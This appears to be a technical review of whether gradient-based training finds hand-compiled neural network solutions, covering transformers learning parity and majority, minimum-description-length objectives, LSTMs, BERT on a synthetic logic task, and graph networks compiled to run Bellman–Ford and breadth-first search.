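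The dependence on weights is not a defect when the question is what training can reach, because optimizers depend on the weights too. Kim (2026) proves in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* that gradient descent, AdamW and other standard optimizers take rescaled copies of one transformer along different paths. Multiplying a query matrix by c and dividing the key matrix by c makes the query gradient c times smaller and the key gradient c times larger. Adam largely cancels these factors and takes steps of the same size in both copies. These steps are too small for the enlarged query matrix and too large for the shrunken key matrix, so the copies compute different functions after one update.

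Kim tested this on a language model with 123.8 million parameters. After 10,000 training steps, he rescaled pairs of matrices by factors that grew with depth, which changed the validation loss by less than 0.0001. He then trained the original and the rescaled copy for another 5,000 steps with a fresh optimizer. The original and the rescaled copy reached average perplexities (a measure of prediction error) of 20.84 and 24.62 over seven runs. Regularly rebalancing the pairs lowered the rescaled copy's perplexity to 20.85.

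Without deliberate rescaling, rebalancing made almost no difference in Kim's comparisons, so this effect is unlikely to explain why ordinary training fails to learn parity. It does affect experiments that start from known solutions, because training that drifts away from one set of hand-set weights might stay near a rescaled copy of them.

A volume argument avoids having to choose a copy. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) consider all weights within a bounded region and set ε to 0. They prove that, for almost every choice of weights, once N is large enough, the network has at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) strings of length N on which flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. Here D is the length of the vectors and L is the number of layers. Parity has no such strings, so the weights that compute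 it with a fixed margin at arbitrarily large lengths have zero volume, and rescaling cannot make that volume positive.

Zero volume in the limit is a poor predictor of whether training will succeed at practical lengths. For the size of network that Hahn and Rofin trained, the theorem's formula gives N^26.75, which exceeds the total number of strings, 2^N, at every length from 2 to 205 bits. The guarantee therefore cannot apply below 206 bits, far beyond the lengths at which the parity experiments failed. The theorem also rules out FIRST, which transformers learn reliably at moderate lengths. Chiang and Cholak found that networks trained on FIRST with very short strings did hardly better than guessing at length 1,000, but multiplying the attention scores by log n fixed this.

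### Majority, where training finds another solution

Neither theorem rules out majority, and Kövér and colleagues report that transformers learn it reliably at moderate lengths. A known one-layer solution sets all query and key weights to zero, so attention averages the bits and a linear classifier checks whether the average is above one half. Chiang and Cholak's first layer counts the bits in the same way, but majority doesn't require identifying the exact total.

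A small experiment in 2026 compared this solution with what training finds. The transformer had one layer, one attention head and one-dimensional vectors, and its classifier took the average over all positions as input. After training with Adam on strings of length 11, all ten runs had perfect accuracy at length 301. Plain gradient descent on random batches did no better than chance, so success depended on the optimizer even for this easy function.

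None of the ten runs found uniform attention. Attention scores were about +0.55 between tokens of the same kind and −0.55 between tokens of different kinds, so each 1 attended mainly to 1s and each 0 mainly to 0s. This also computes majority, because the two groups balance when the string has equal numbers of 1s and 0s. With 60% ones, the average that reaches the classifier is about 62%, compared with 60% under uniform attention, so the learned attention slightly increases the margin.

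The training data determined whether the network found a useful solution. Accuracy averaged 95.5% after training on random strings of odd length, but 70.9% after training on random strings of even length. About 22% of the even-length strings were ties, which the experiment labelled 0. Removing the ties raised accuracy to 95.8%, and making them 30% of the data lowered it to 54.5%, even with equal numbers of both labels. Without ties, an unequal mix of labels did not lower accuracy.

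The network may have learned a threshold from the ties that works only for short strings. To label ties as 0 and 12-bit strings with seven 1s as 1, it needs a threshold between 50% and 58%. A threshold of 54% does this, but on a 301-bit string it gives the wrong answer whenever the share of 1s is between 50% and 54%.

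## Compiled weights that a compression objective prefers and optimizers miss

The ordinary training objective may be why parity networks trained on short strings fail on long ones. On strings of up to 20 bits, a network that has memorized which totals are odd can have as low a loss as one that runs ALTA's sequential program. If training still missed the sequential program under an objective that clearly favoured it, the optimizer would be the likely cause. Shaw and three colleagues built and tested such an objective in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*.

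### Measuring a network in bits

The objective follows the principle of *minimum description length* (MDL), which treats learning as data compression. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the training strings, and the sender has to transmit the correct answers in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a model h and then whatever the receiver still needs to get the answers Y from the model's predictions on the inputs X. The total is

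bits = −log₂ α(h) − log₂ p(Y | X; h)

Here α(h) is the probability an agreed prior assigns to the model, and p(Y | X; h) is the probability the model assigns to the correct answers. The second term is the usual cross-entropy, summed over the training set.

The parity training set has 100,000 strings, and about half have an odd number of ones, so sending the answers without a model takes about 100,000 bits. A network that is nearly certain of every correct answer brings the second term close to zero, but it saves bits only if its weights take fewer than 100,000 bits to describe.

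The first term depends on the prior, and a poor choice can make a simple network look complicated. The ideal measure would be the function's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that computes it, but no algorithm can compute this in general. Shaw and colleagues prove that some objectives for transformers come within a constant of the total this measure would give on any dataset, in the limit as the number of layers and the input length grow. The proof uses ALTA to compile a transformer that simulates a Turing machine. The result applies only to the objective's minimum, and on a task as small as parity the constant could outweigh everything else.

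### Why compiled weights are cheap

Gradient descent needs an objective with slopes, so Shaw and colleagues give each weight a distribution q over possible values, usually a single bell curve (a Gaussian). The objective becomes

bits = KL(q ‖ α) + average of −log₂ p(Y | X; θ) over weights θ drawn from q

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from the prior. A weight that must take an exact value adds bits to this term, but a weight that does not affect the answers can keep the prior's distribution and add none.

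Their prior is a *Gaussian mixture*, a weighted sum of several bell curves whose centres, widths and shares are trained along with the network. A group of weights shares one mixture. If the weights in a group take only a few distinct values, the best mixture has a very narrow curve at each value. A weight whose value makes up a fraction pᵢ of the group then costs −log₂ pᵢ bits, and N weights cost

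N · H(p) = −N Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Compiled networks suit this prior because most of their weights are 0 and the rest repeat a few values. A group of 1,000 weights with 980 zeros, ten 1s and ten −1s takes about 161 bits in total.

A prior with a single bell curve cannot save bits in this way. Suppose the sign of one weight has to store one random bit. With narrow curves at −1 and 1, this takes exactly one bit. With a single curve of mean 0 and variance 1, storing the correct sign 99.9% of the time takes at least 1.7 bits, and the number of bits grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

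### Parity from random and compiled starts

The parity experiment uses the same string lengths as ALTA's own parity runs. The transformer has 42 layers, two attention heads, vectors of 128 numbers and 512 hidden units per MLP. Networks this deep would not train without normalization, so Shaw and colleagues used one based on the tanh function, which maps numbers to between −1 and 1. They adapted the ALTA compiler to this normalization and padded the compiled weights with zeros so that the sequential program fits the architecture used for training.

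| Start | Objective | Model cost (bits) | Data cost (bits) | Training accuracy | Accuracy on 21–40 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | – | 17.2 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 6.5 million | 163.5 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled | Description length | about 2,000 | 0.0 | 100% | 100% |

Under the ordinary objective, the compiled network has almost no advantage, since 17.2 bits over 100,000 strings is already close to zero. Under the new objective, it is more than 3,000 times cheaper than the network that training found. (A separate comparison of optimizers lists a model cost of 2.81 million bits for the randomly started network, with the same 60.4% accuracy. The gap is still more than a thousandfold.)

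The randomly started network also did far worse on the objective than a trivial network with every weight at zero. The all-zero network gives both answers a probability of one half, so encoding the data takes about 100,000 bits and encoding the weights takes almost none. Training ended at a total 65 times higher. The new objective raised accuracy on longer strings by only four points, which could be chance because there were no repeated runs.

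The compiled row does not show that training would stay at the compiled solution. Shaw and colleagues trained from the random starts for 50,000 steps, but they do not report how many steps, if any, they trained from the compiled start. They centred each weight's distribution on its compiled value, gave it a small fixed variance, and calculated the best prior directly from how often each value occurs. This is enough to compute every number in the row without training.

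The experiment therefore proves that this architecture has a much better solution that training missed, but not that the very best solution generalizes. A network scoring below 2,000 bits might fit the short strings and fail on longer ones, and ruling that out would require an exhaustive search, which is infeasible.

The evidence against the optimizer also covers only two methods, Adam and plain stochastic gradient descent. Plain stochastic gradient descent did worse, needing 158,000 bits to encode the data, more than coin-flipping would need, and reaching 49.6% accuracy on longer strings. Shaw and colleagues did not explore starting distributions exhaustively, and they suggest trying other learning-rate schedules and optimizers that use the curvature of the loss.

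### A prior that collapses to one cluster

To find out what goes wrong, Shaw and colleagues turned to a much smaller problem, in which an MLP must output the four bits it receives. The MLP has 16 hidden units and 148 weights and biases, which all share one prior, a mixture of three Gaussians.

A hand-built solution uses only three distinct values for its weights and biases. Four hidden units each copy one bit, with incoming and outgoing weights of 20. Every bias is −10, and all other weights are 0. For an input of 1, the hidden unit's value is 20 − 10 = 10, so the output unit receives 200 − 10 = 190, which the final sigmoid converts to a probability of almost exactly 1. For an input of 0, the hidden unit's value is 0 and the output unit receives −10, which gives a probability of about 0.00005.

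The training loss multiplies the model cost by a coefficient, and a larger coefficient favors simpler networks more strongly. The table shows the results for the description-length objective.

| Start | Coefficient | Model cost (bits) | Data cost (bits) | Total (bits) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 2.87 | 2,640 | 2,640 | 54% |
| Random | 0.1 | 31.9 | 1,900 | 1,930 | 63% |
| Random | 0.01 | 224 | 112 | 337 | 100% |
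| Random | 0.001 | 288 | 53.9 | 342 | 100% |
| Random | 0.0001 | 298 | 50.9 | 349 | 100% |
| By hand | 0.1 | 98.7 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 100% |

Training under high compression pressure produced a small network that had learned little. Training under low pressure produced an accurate network, but its compressed size was more than three times that of the handwritten solution.

In this experiment, some training probably followed the hand-set initialization. Exact copies of the three values would take about 128 bits under the entropy formula, more than the 98.7 reported. The total could be reduced because 12 of the hidden units do nothing, and moving their biases from −10 to 0 would bring it to about 89 bits.

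From a random start, the prior's three curves merged into a single broad hump, while the prior for the hand-built solution has separate narrow peaks. Shaw and colleagues suggest this collapse as one possible cause of the failure. It may happen because random weights are spread continuously, so a single hump fits them well. With that prior, moving a weight to a value that others share doesn't reduce the bits needed to encode it, so nothing pushes the weights to cluster.

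They did not test whether preventing the collapse would fix the problem, or show that the collapse also happens in the parity transformer. One could start the transformer with random weights but with the compiled network's prior. If training then found a solution that scores well on the compression objective, the collapse would be the main obstacle.

*Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression* (2017) describes a related difficulty with an older compression method that uses the same kind of prior. The method retrains networks that already work, using a mixture of 17 bell curves, which can collapse so fast that some weights are "left behind". The paper's remedies are to tune the mixture's learning rate and to add a prior on the curves' variances. Because the method starts from trained networks, it does not have to find the solution and the clusters at the same time.

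### Recurrent networks that are known to be correct

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) had already compared description length with standard objectives in recurrent networks. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, they manually set the weights of an LSTM, a recurrent network with a gated memory, to predict the next symbol in strings of n a's followed by n b's. One memory cell adds 1 for every "a" and subtracts 1 for every "b", which is correct for any n.

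They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, on strings with n up to 21. The network with the best validation loss was correct up to n = 72. At n = 73, it began to accept strings with one "b" too few. Its accuracy on the predictable symbols was 77.3% for n up to 1,500.

For the description-length objective, Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction and count the bits needed to encode it, so +2/5 takes 13 bits. Standard penalties instead add up the weights' absolute values (L1) or squares (L2), so they don't count the information that a small weight with many digits can store.

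The hand-set network had a description length of about 3,920 bits, while the lowest description length around the best trained network was about 5,880. With the weakest L1 penalty, the ranking reversed, and the lowest loss was 250 around the hand-set network and 16.7 around the trained one. This is a weak test of moderate penalties because the penalty far outweighed the data, as both networks had a cross-entropy of only 0.358, and because the hand-set network uses weights as large as 254 to hold its gates open or shut.

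The hand-set network was the lowest point under description length on a plot that covered only two random directions through the space of weights. It need not be a minimum in every direction, and the same is true of the coordinate-wise minima in ALTA's theorems.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to six formal languages in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. They placed a correct network in a population of random ones and ran a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters networks and keeps those with better scores. When the score was description length, the best-scoring network had the lowest test loss on every language.

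The search did not always keep the correct network, however. For a language of matched parentheses and brackets, it replaced a 579-bit network with a 327-bit one whose test loss was 2% above the optimum. This lowered the total description length, network plus data, from about 2,701 to 2,457 bits. For a small fragment of English, the selected network gave zero probability to a symbol that can occur. A slightly wrong network can therefore have a shorter total description than the correct one if the correct one is long and the training set is small.

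Abudy and colleagues also started gradient descent from correct weights on three languages, with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or none. Test loss rose in every case, though often only slightly. For strings of a's and b's, it rose from 0.1% above the optimum to between 0.2% and 0.5%. The largest rise was on matched parentheses with the L1 penalty, from 0.8% to 5.0%. They could not run the same test for description length, because their method of counting bits gives no usable gradient.

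Some drift is unavoidable in these tasks even without a penalty. The networks predict random strings, and a finite sample never has exactly the true frequencies, so a network can lower its training loss by fitting the sample's chance deviations. Parity has no such randomness, and its correct solution can bring the training loss as close to zero as any other. The drift in recurrent networks therefore does not show that training would move a network away from a known solution to parity.

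### Can small weights also mean short programs?

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, gives a theoretical reason not to dismiss penalties on weight size. He studies looped transformers whose weights are multiples of a fixed step δ, up to some maximum. For the smallest weights that compute a function f, he proves that

Σ |w|ᵖ / δᵖ ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

where K(f) is the function's Kolmogorov complexity and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The case p = 1 corresponds to an L1 penalty and p = 2 to an L2 penalty. Every nonzero weight has a size of at least δ, so a small sum means few nonzero weights. Describing the network then mostly comes down to listing where those weights are, at a cost of roughly log₂ K(f) bits each.

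The fixed step prevents information from being hidden in the digits of a tiny weight. Finer steps make this partly possible again, and the two views are compatible. Musat's result also applies only to the global optimum and doesn't establish whether training reaches it. The parity experiment shows the same gap between the optimum and what training finds, for another objective.

### Searching without gradient descent

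Evolutionary search has found correct networks by minimizing description length, without being given a correct network to start from. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), such a search on strings of n a's and n b's reached the best possible loss on both training and test data. When an L2 penalty replaced description length in the same search, the test loss was infinite because the network gave zero probability to a symbol that occurred.

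Such searches may not scale to complicated programs. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) considers methods that learn about a candidate program only through a score, such as evolutionary search and simulated annealing. It proves a trade-off for these methods: the structure available to the search plus the logarithm of the remaining search must be at least a certain fraction of the Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence the program has to generate. Without structure, the search therefore grows exponentially with that complexity. Gradient descent also uses the slope of the score, so this result does not cover it.

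Elser and Lal (2026), in *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, replace the loss with constraints. Every unit outputs −1 or 1, and its weighted sum has to stay a minimum distance away from 0, which in practice limits each unit to a few inputs. The method gives every training example its own copy of the network. One operation changes the copies as little as possible so that each unit obeys its rule (z_A), and another makes the copies agree (z_B). The update is

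z ← z + β(z_A − z_B)

where z contains all weights and values, and β sets the step size. The gap between z_A and z_B can grow along the way, which allows the search to leave dead ends.

Elser and Lal tested this on random five-layer logic circuits with 32 input and 32 output bits. With 256 or more training examples, their method's accuracy on new inputs rose towards 100% within a million iterations, while gradient descent showed no sign of reaching that level. Their method differs from gradient descent in both how it searches and which solutions it allows, since its constraints exclude most complicated circuits. The networks are not transformers, and the method does not minimize a description length.

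*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) keeps gradient descent but does not require it to reach exact weights. It trains a neural controller, extracts a discrete model from it by a fixed rule, and checks that this model exactly matches the target algorithm. Extraction can remove small numerical errors, but gradient descent must still get close enough to the right algorithm for the rule to recover it.

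## Logic and graph search solved by hand-set weights, and what training does instead

When Abudy and colleagues started gradient descent from correct recurrent networks, the test loss rose, though often only slightly. Experiments like this separate two problems. Training may be unable to find a known solution, or it may leave the solution even when it starts there. Both problems also arise with a transformer that draws conclusions from if-then rules and with a set of graph networks that search graphs and find shortest paths.

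### Forward chaining in BERT

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, set the weights of BERT, a 12-layer transformer language model, to solve a logic task called SimpleLogic. Each problem gives facts, rules and a query in a fixed English template, and the answer is true if the query follows from the facts and rules. The statements are adjectives from a list of 150, and their meanings don't affect the answer. A problem has 5 to 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules, each with one to three conditions. Van den Broeck (2023), in *AI can learn from data. But can it learn to reason?*, puts the number of possible problems at about 10³⁶⁰.

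A standard algorithm called *forward chaining* solves every such problem. It applies all rules whose conditions it has already proved, adds their conclusions to the facts, and repeats this until nothing new appears. Suppose the facts are "kind" and "tidy", and the rules are

```
kind and tidy -> calm
calm -> proud
proud and loud -> rude
```

The first round proves "calm" and the second proves "proud". "Rude" stays unproved because nothing proves "loud". A problem's reasoning depth is roughly the number of rounds it takes, and SimpleLogic limits this depth to six.

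In the hand-set network, the first layer parses the text and stores each rule as a vector with four slots, three for the conditions and one for the conclusion. Each slot has 64 numbers, most of which hold a random code for the adjective. The last number is a truth value, 1 for proved and 0 for unproved. Rules with fewer than three conditions get dummy conditions that are always true, and a fact is a rule with only dummy conditions.

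Each later layer performs one round. Three attention heads, one per condition, check whether any rule has already proved that condition. A head compares the condition with the conclusion of every rule:

score = β · (match + truth/4)

Here match is the dot product of the two codes, which is 1 for the same adjective and below 0.5 for different ones, and truth is the truth value of the conclusion. A proved conclusion with the right adjective scores 1.25β, an unproved one with the right adjective scores β, and a conclusion with any other adjective scores less than 0.75β. Zhang and colleagues require β to be above 300 ln 10, or about 691. After the usual scaling, a proved match then scores about 22 points higher than an unproved one and gets over a billion times as much attention.

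The MLP adds the three truth values that the heads return. Calling the sum S, it computes

conclusion = 10 · (max(0, S − 2.3) − max(0, S − 2.4))

The heads return at least 0.8 for a proved condition and at most 0.2 for an unproved one. If all three conditions are proved, S is at least 2.4 and the conclusion gets the value 1. If any is unproved, S is at most 2.2 and the conclusion gets 0.

A network with n layers can handle n − 2 rounds, so BERT can handle ten. Zhang and colleagues implemented the weights in BERT's architecture, and the network solved every problem up to that depth. The architecture can therefore express the solution and has four more rounds than it needs.

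### Two samples of the same problems

Zhang and colleagues generated problems in two ways. *Rule-Priority* (RP) draws random facts and rules, then computes the answer by forward chaining. *Label-Priority* (LP) decides which adjectives are true, then draws facts and rules that agree with this choice. Both methods can produce any SimpleLogic problem, but with different probabilities. Each dataset had 80,000 problems per depth, 560,000 in all, split into training, validation and test sets. They started BERT from its usual pretrained weights and trained it only on final answers. The table shows test accuracy in percent at each reasoning depth.

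| Depth | Trained on RP, tested on RP | Trained on RP, tested on LP | Trained on LP, tested on RP | Trained on LP, tested on LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 66.9 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 53.0 | 99.9 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 54.2 | 99.9 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 59.5 | 99.7 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 65.6 | 99.7 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 69.2 | 99.0 |

Mixing the two datasets did not help with a third. A network trained on the mixture scored 95.6% at depth 6 on the mixture but 55.2% on a variant of LP in which adjectives have more alternative proofs. In the 2023 version of the paper, a T5 model also did nearly perfectly on its training distribution but failed on others.

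Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT did not learn to reason, since a network that ran forward chaining would do equally well on every sample. The evidence is clearest for the network trained on LP, which scored only 66.9% on RP problems that take a single round. It is less clear for the network trained on RP, which scored above 99% on LP problems up to depth 2. That network may carry out a few rounds of forward chaining and guess when a problem needs more, but testing this would require examining its internal vectors.

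### Guessing from the number of rules

The guesses can be good because simple counts correlate with the answer. Adding a rule never makes a proved statement unprovable, so statements are more likely to be provable in problems with many rules. In the RP data, the answer is "true" for about half of the problems with 38 rules and for 92.7% of those with 80. The number of facts and the average number of conditions per rule also correlate with the answer. These correlations differ in strength between RP and LP, so a network that relies on them in one dataset makes mistakes in the other.

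To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of RP in which half of the answers are "true" for any number of rules up to 80. At depth 6, the accuracy of the network trained on ordinary RP fell from 95.5% on ordinary problems to 88.3% on balanced ones. They attribute the whole drop to the network's use of the number of rules. But a network trained on the balanced data also did worse on balanced problems (94.4%) than on ordinary ones (97.0%), so they are probably somewhat harder in other ways too.

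Training on balanced data raised accuracy on LP problems of depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%. Reliance on the number of rules therefore accounts for part of the failure, but a gap of 26 points remains between balanced RP and LP. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rest to other correlations, which they consider too numerous to remove. If a fraction p of the problems in some group have the answer "true", balancing the group by discarding problems takes

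1 / (2(1 − p))

times as much data. Among problems with 15 facts, p is 0.908 and the factor is 5.5. Fixing the average rule length as well raises the factor to 20, and fixing the number of rules too raises it to 55.6.

Pairing each set of facts and rules with two queries, one provable and one not, may be a less wasteful way to balance the data than discarding problems. No count that depends only on the facts and rules would then help predict the answer. Shortcuts based on counts that involve the query, such as the number of rules that conclude it, would remain.

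It is also unclear whether the data or the optimizer is at fault. The network trained on RP averaged 98.6% over the seven depths on new RP problems, where forward chaining would get 100%, so enough RP problems would distinguish the learned solution from forward chaining. If BERT fit every training problem, the data allowed a wrong solution; if not, the optimizer missed a better one that was available. Zhang and colleagues report only test accuracy, so we can't tell which happened. Van den Broeck, a co-author, doubts that larger transformers would help, because accuracy on the training distribution is already about 99%. That leaves little error for further training to correct.

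### Other logic data and proofs as supervision

*Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (2022) reports a similar failure on a different task, judging whether sentences in restricted forms of English contradict each other. Models trained on specially constructed problems transferred poorly to random ones. For one form of English, the constructed problems included every possible pattern of contradiction, so missing patterns cannot explain the failure there.

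*Reasoning in Transformers* (2024) added proofs to the SimpleLogic data and compared two ways to use them. A network that learned to write whole proofs still relied on shortcuts. A second network, which learned to choose one inference at a time, avoided them. A symbolic program repeated this step and kept track of what had been proved, so the network only had to learn the single step.

None of this tests whether training would keep BERT at the hand-set weights. A 2025 study of graph networks cites Zhang and colleagues for the claim that further training led away from the correct solution, but Zhang and colleagues ran the hand-set network without training it, so their paper contains no such experiment.

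The formulas suggest that the solution tolerates only small errors. If training raised the factor of 10 on the first term of the MLP's formula to 10.5 and left the second at 10, a fact would get the value 10.5 × 0.7 − 10 × 0.6 = 1.35 instead of 1. In the next round, a rule with two such facts and one unproved condition would have S = 2.7, and the network would wrongly accept its conclusion. But mistakes like this raise the loss, so gradient descent might correct the weight before it reached 10.5.

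### Shortest paths in four numbers

The 2025 study did run this test, compiling algorithms into *graph attention networks*, in which each node of a graph has a vector and attends only to itself and the nodes it shares an edge with. The network repeats one update with the same weights, so information travels one edge per step.

The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the shortest path from a starting node to every other node. In the compiled version, each node's vector has only four numbers:

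(distance, visited, predecessor, id)

Each node's vector stores the length of the best path found so far as its distance, the id of the previous node on that path as its predecessor, and a visited value that is 1 once the node has been reached. At each step, the model adds each visited neighbour's distance to the length of the connecting edge. The smallest sum becomes the node's distance, and that neighbour's id becomes its predecessor. A node without visited neighbours keeps its old vector. Attention can pick the minimum because multiplying the sums by a large negative number before the softmax gives nearly all the attention to the smallest.

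Take four nodes A, B, C and D with ids 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and start at A. The edges are A–B (length 0.2), A–C (0.9), B–C (0.3) and C–D (0.4). The vectors change as follows:

| Step | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 0.25, 0.25) | (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0.75, 0.75) |
| 1 | (0.2, 1, 0, 0.25) | (0.9, 1, 0, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0.75, 0.75) |
| 2 | (0.2, 1, 0, 0.25) | (0.5, 1, 0.25, 0.5) | (1.3, 1, 0.5, 0.75) |
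| 3 | (0.2, 1, 0, 0.25) | (0.5, 1, 0.25, 0.5) | (0.9, 1, 0.5, 0.75) |

Step 2 updates C's distance to that of the shorter path through B, but it computes D's distance from C's old distance of 0.9. Step 3 corrects D's distance.

The researchers worked out these weights by hand before they had a compiler, then wrote a matching program. Their other compiled algorithm is breadth-first search, which visits all nodes one edge from the start, then all nodes two edges away, and so on. Its program leaves out the distances and chooses the visited neighbour with the lowest id. Each algorithm fits in a network of about 500 parameters.

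The architecture differs from the standard one in two ways meant to make compiling easier. One change makes edge lengths available when the model computes a node's new vector. The other adds a matrix of biases to the attention scores. The matrix has one entry for each pair of nodes, so it works only for graphs of a fixed size.

### Three algorithms on larger graphs

The researchers trained networks on the CLRS benchmark, a collection of classical algorithms with their execution traces. Besides the two compiled algorithms, they used depth-first search, which follows one path to its end, then backs up to try the next branch. The training graphs had 4 to 16 nodes, and the table gives mean accuracy on larger test graphs.

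| Training targets | Breadth-first search | Bellman–Ford | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and standard traces | 94.8% | 86.6% | 11.8% |
| Answers and altered traces | 92.9% | – | 11.7% |
| Answers only | 98.7% | 90.1% | 16.5% |

At the sizes used in training, all three reached about 99%. The researchers altered the traces to test two simple explanations for the low score on depth-first search. Depth-first traces are longer, so the researchers lengthened the breadth-first traces by visiting one neighbour at a time. Depth-first traces also contain more variables, so they removed the visiting times, the current edge and the stack of unfinished nodes. Neither change made much difference.

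Depth-first search is the least informative of the three about solutions that training misses, because the researchers compiled programs into weights only for the other two algorithms. It may well be possible to write weights for depth-first search, for example by moving a marker from node to node and storing the way back in the predecessors. Until someone does, the architecture remains a possible cause of the failure.

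Bellman–Ford provides better evidence, but not from the networks in the table, which lacked the changes that let the architecture hold the compiled weights. The researchers also trained the 500-parameter networks from 1,024 random starts. With the changes, the networks averaged 74.4% on Bellman–Ford, and the best scored 88.8%. On breadth-first search, they averaged 93.3%, and the best scored 99.3%. Training therefore missed an exact Bellman–Ford solution of the same size in every run. However, a network this small leaves little room for alternative solutions, and larger networks with access to edge lengths averaged 90.7%.

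### Traces that do not make a network faithful

Accuracy was higher without traces for all three algorithms, even though ALTA's networks had learned single steps of parity from traces and could repeat them on longer strings. For breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford, the traces themselves may not have lowered accuracy, because the runs with standard traces included less favourable settings, such as added regularization. But the networks did not need traces to learn either algorithm.

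Traces also did not make the networks faithful to the algorithm. The researchers measured faithfulness by how accurately a network predicts the variables in the trace at each step and by how closely its attention matches the algorithm's. On both measures, networks trained on breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford resembled the algorithm for the first few steps at best. Neither measure was strongly related to task accuracy.

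Both measures can underrate a network. The paper points out that a network trained on breadth-first search may track visited nodes internally even when the part that reads out the trace fails to decode them. A network can also compute the right predecessors with attention patterns that differ from the compiled ones.

A separate analysis of a graph network trained to predict shortest-path distances did find a small group of neurons that carries out Bellman–Ford. Training seemed to isolate this group from a larger one long after the network had begun to generalize. Training can therefore find faithful solutions in some graph networks, and longer training may make them easier to see.

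The traces may have worked in ALTA and not here because they were used differently in training. Shaw and colleagues gave the MLP the correct values before every step and compiled the attention heads. The graph networks had to learn their attention, and the listed settings made them continue from their own predictions. An early error then changes the input to every later step, which fits the observation that predictions were good at first and poor later.

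Theory also supports training on isolated steps. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proves that graph networks can learn to execute certain algorithms exactly if the MLP at each node trains on a small set of binary instructions for its local update. The proof applies to infinitely wide networks and does not cover training on whole runs. One could test this kind of supervision in the CLRS experiments by supplying the correct state before every step during training, then running the network on its own predictions.

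### Training that starts at the compiled weights

When the researchers continued training from their compiled weights, accuracy often fell. The two compiled algorithms averaged 80.8% and 82.0% afterwards, with standard deviations of about 15 points, though their best runs scored 97.7% and 100%. Results depended strongly on the order of the training examples, so some runs stayed at or near a correct solution and others moved far from it.

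The researchers call the compiled solutions unstable and suggest two reasons. One is that gradients from small batches are noisy. The other is a *scalar bottleneck*, meaning that a single number holds a node's entire distance or predecessor, so any error in that number affects the result. For noise to contribute, the compiled solutions must still have some small loss, because a network with exactly zero loss on every example would have a zero gradient on every batch.

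Adam, the study's optimizer, can turn tiny gradients into steps of normal size because it divides each gradient by its recent average size. At the default learning rate of 0.0001, a thousand steps in one direction would move a weight by about 0.1. In a 16-node graph with evenly spaced ids, successive ids differ by about 0.06, so a drift of this size could give a node the wrong predecessor.

The readout for predecessors also gives such errors a very high loss. It scores each node −1,000 × |p − v|, where p is the node's id and v is the stored number. As long as v is closest to the right id, the loss is almost zero. If v passes the midpoint between two ids by 0.01, the wrong node scores 20 points higher and the cross-entropy jumps to about 20. Random guessing among 16 nodes would give a cross-entropy of less than 3.

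This agrees with the researchers' plots of the loss around each solution. The loss was flatter around the trained networks than around the compiled ones, and for breadth-first search it was extremely flat around the trained networks. However, Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling weights can change sharpness without changing the function, so a compiler with smaller constants might produce a flatter solution. The plots for depth-first search are harder to interpret. The researchers first describe a minimum that draws training towards a poor solution, but later say they can't draw strong conclusions from the plots.

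It is unclear whether the objective or the optimizer caused the drift, because the study does not compare the training loss before and after it. Repeating the runs with plain gradient descent would show how much Adam's rescaling contributes.

### Does training favour parallel algorithms?

The researchers designed their comparison to test the hypothesis that neural networks learn parallel algorithms more easily than sequential ones. They state it in terms of NC, the class of problems that many processors can solve in time that grows only as a power of log n, where n is the input size. Breadth-first search and shortest paths belong to this class. Depth-first search with a fixed order of neighbours probably does not, since each choice depends on all the earlier ones. Shaw and colleagues had suggested something similar when their parity networks behaved like the program with the fewest layers.

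The hypothesis fits the ranking of the three algorithms, but NC is an awkward way to describe what the networks do. Information travels one edge per step, so a network running breadth-first search on a chain of n nodes takes about n steps, far more than an NC algorithm would need. The more relevant difference may be that, in breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford, every node can apply the same local rule at the same time.

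The controls rule out only some of the rival explanations. Longer traces did little harm to breadth-first search, but the networks seem to make little use of traces anyway, so they may have learned the same parallel algorithm as before. Errors could also spread further in depth-first search, where one early error can change the predecessors of many later nodes. In breadth-first search, a node's predecessor depends only on which neighbours the search reached first. Testing a sequential algorithm in which early errors stay local would help separate this explanation from the hypothesis.

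SimpleLogic also shows that the existence of a shallow parallel solution does not guarantee that training will find it. If every rule had only one condition, forward chaining would be breadth-first search, with adjectives as nodes and rules as edges. When rules have more conditions, forward chaining still applies all of them at once in each round and finishes within six rounds. BERT has enough layers for this procedure but did not learn it reliably.

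The graph networks get the edges directly and use the same weights at every step, while BERT has to find the rules in text and learn separate weights for each layer. The graph networks must also name a predecessor for every node, which they can't guess from the size of the graph. BERT answers one yes-or-no question, which it can often guess from the number of rules alone. One could test how much this difference matters by training BERT to label every adjective in a problem as provable or not. Guessing from the number of rules would then fail on any problem that has both provable and unprovable adjectives.

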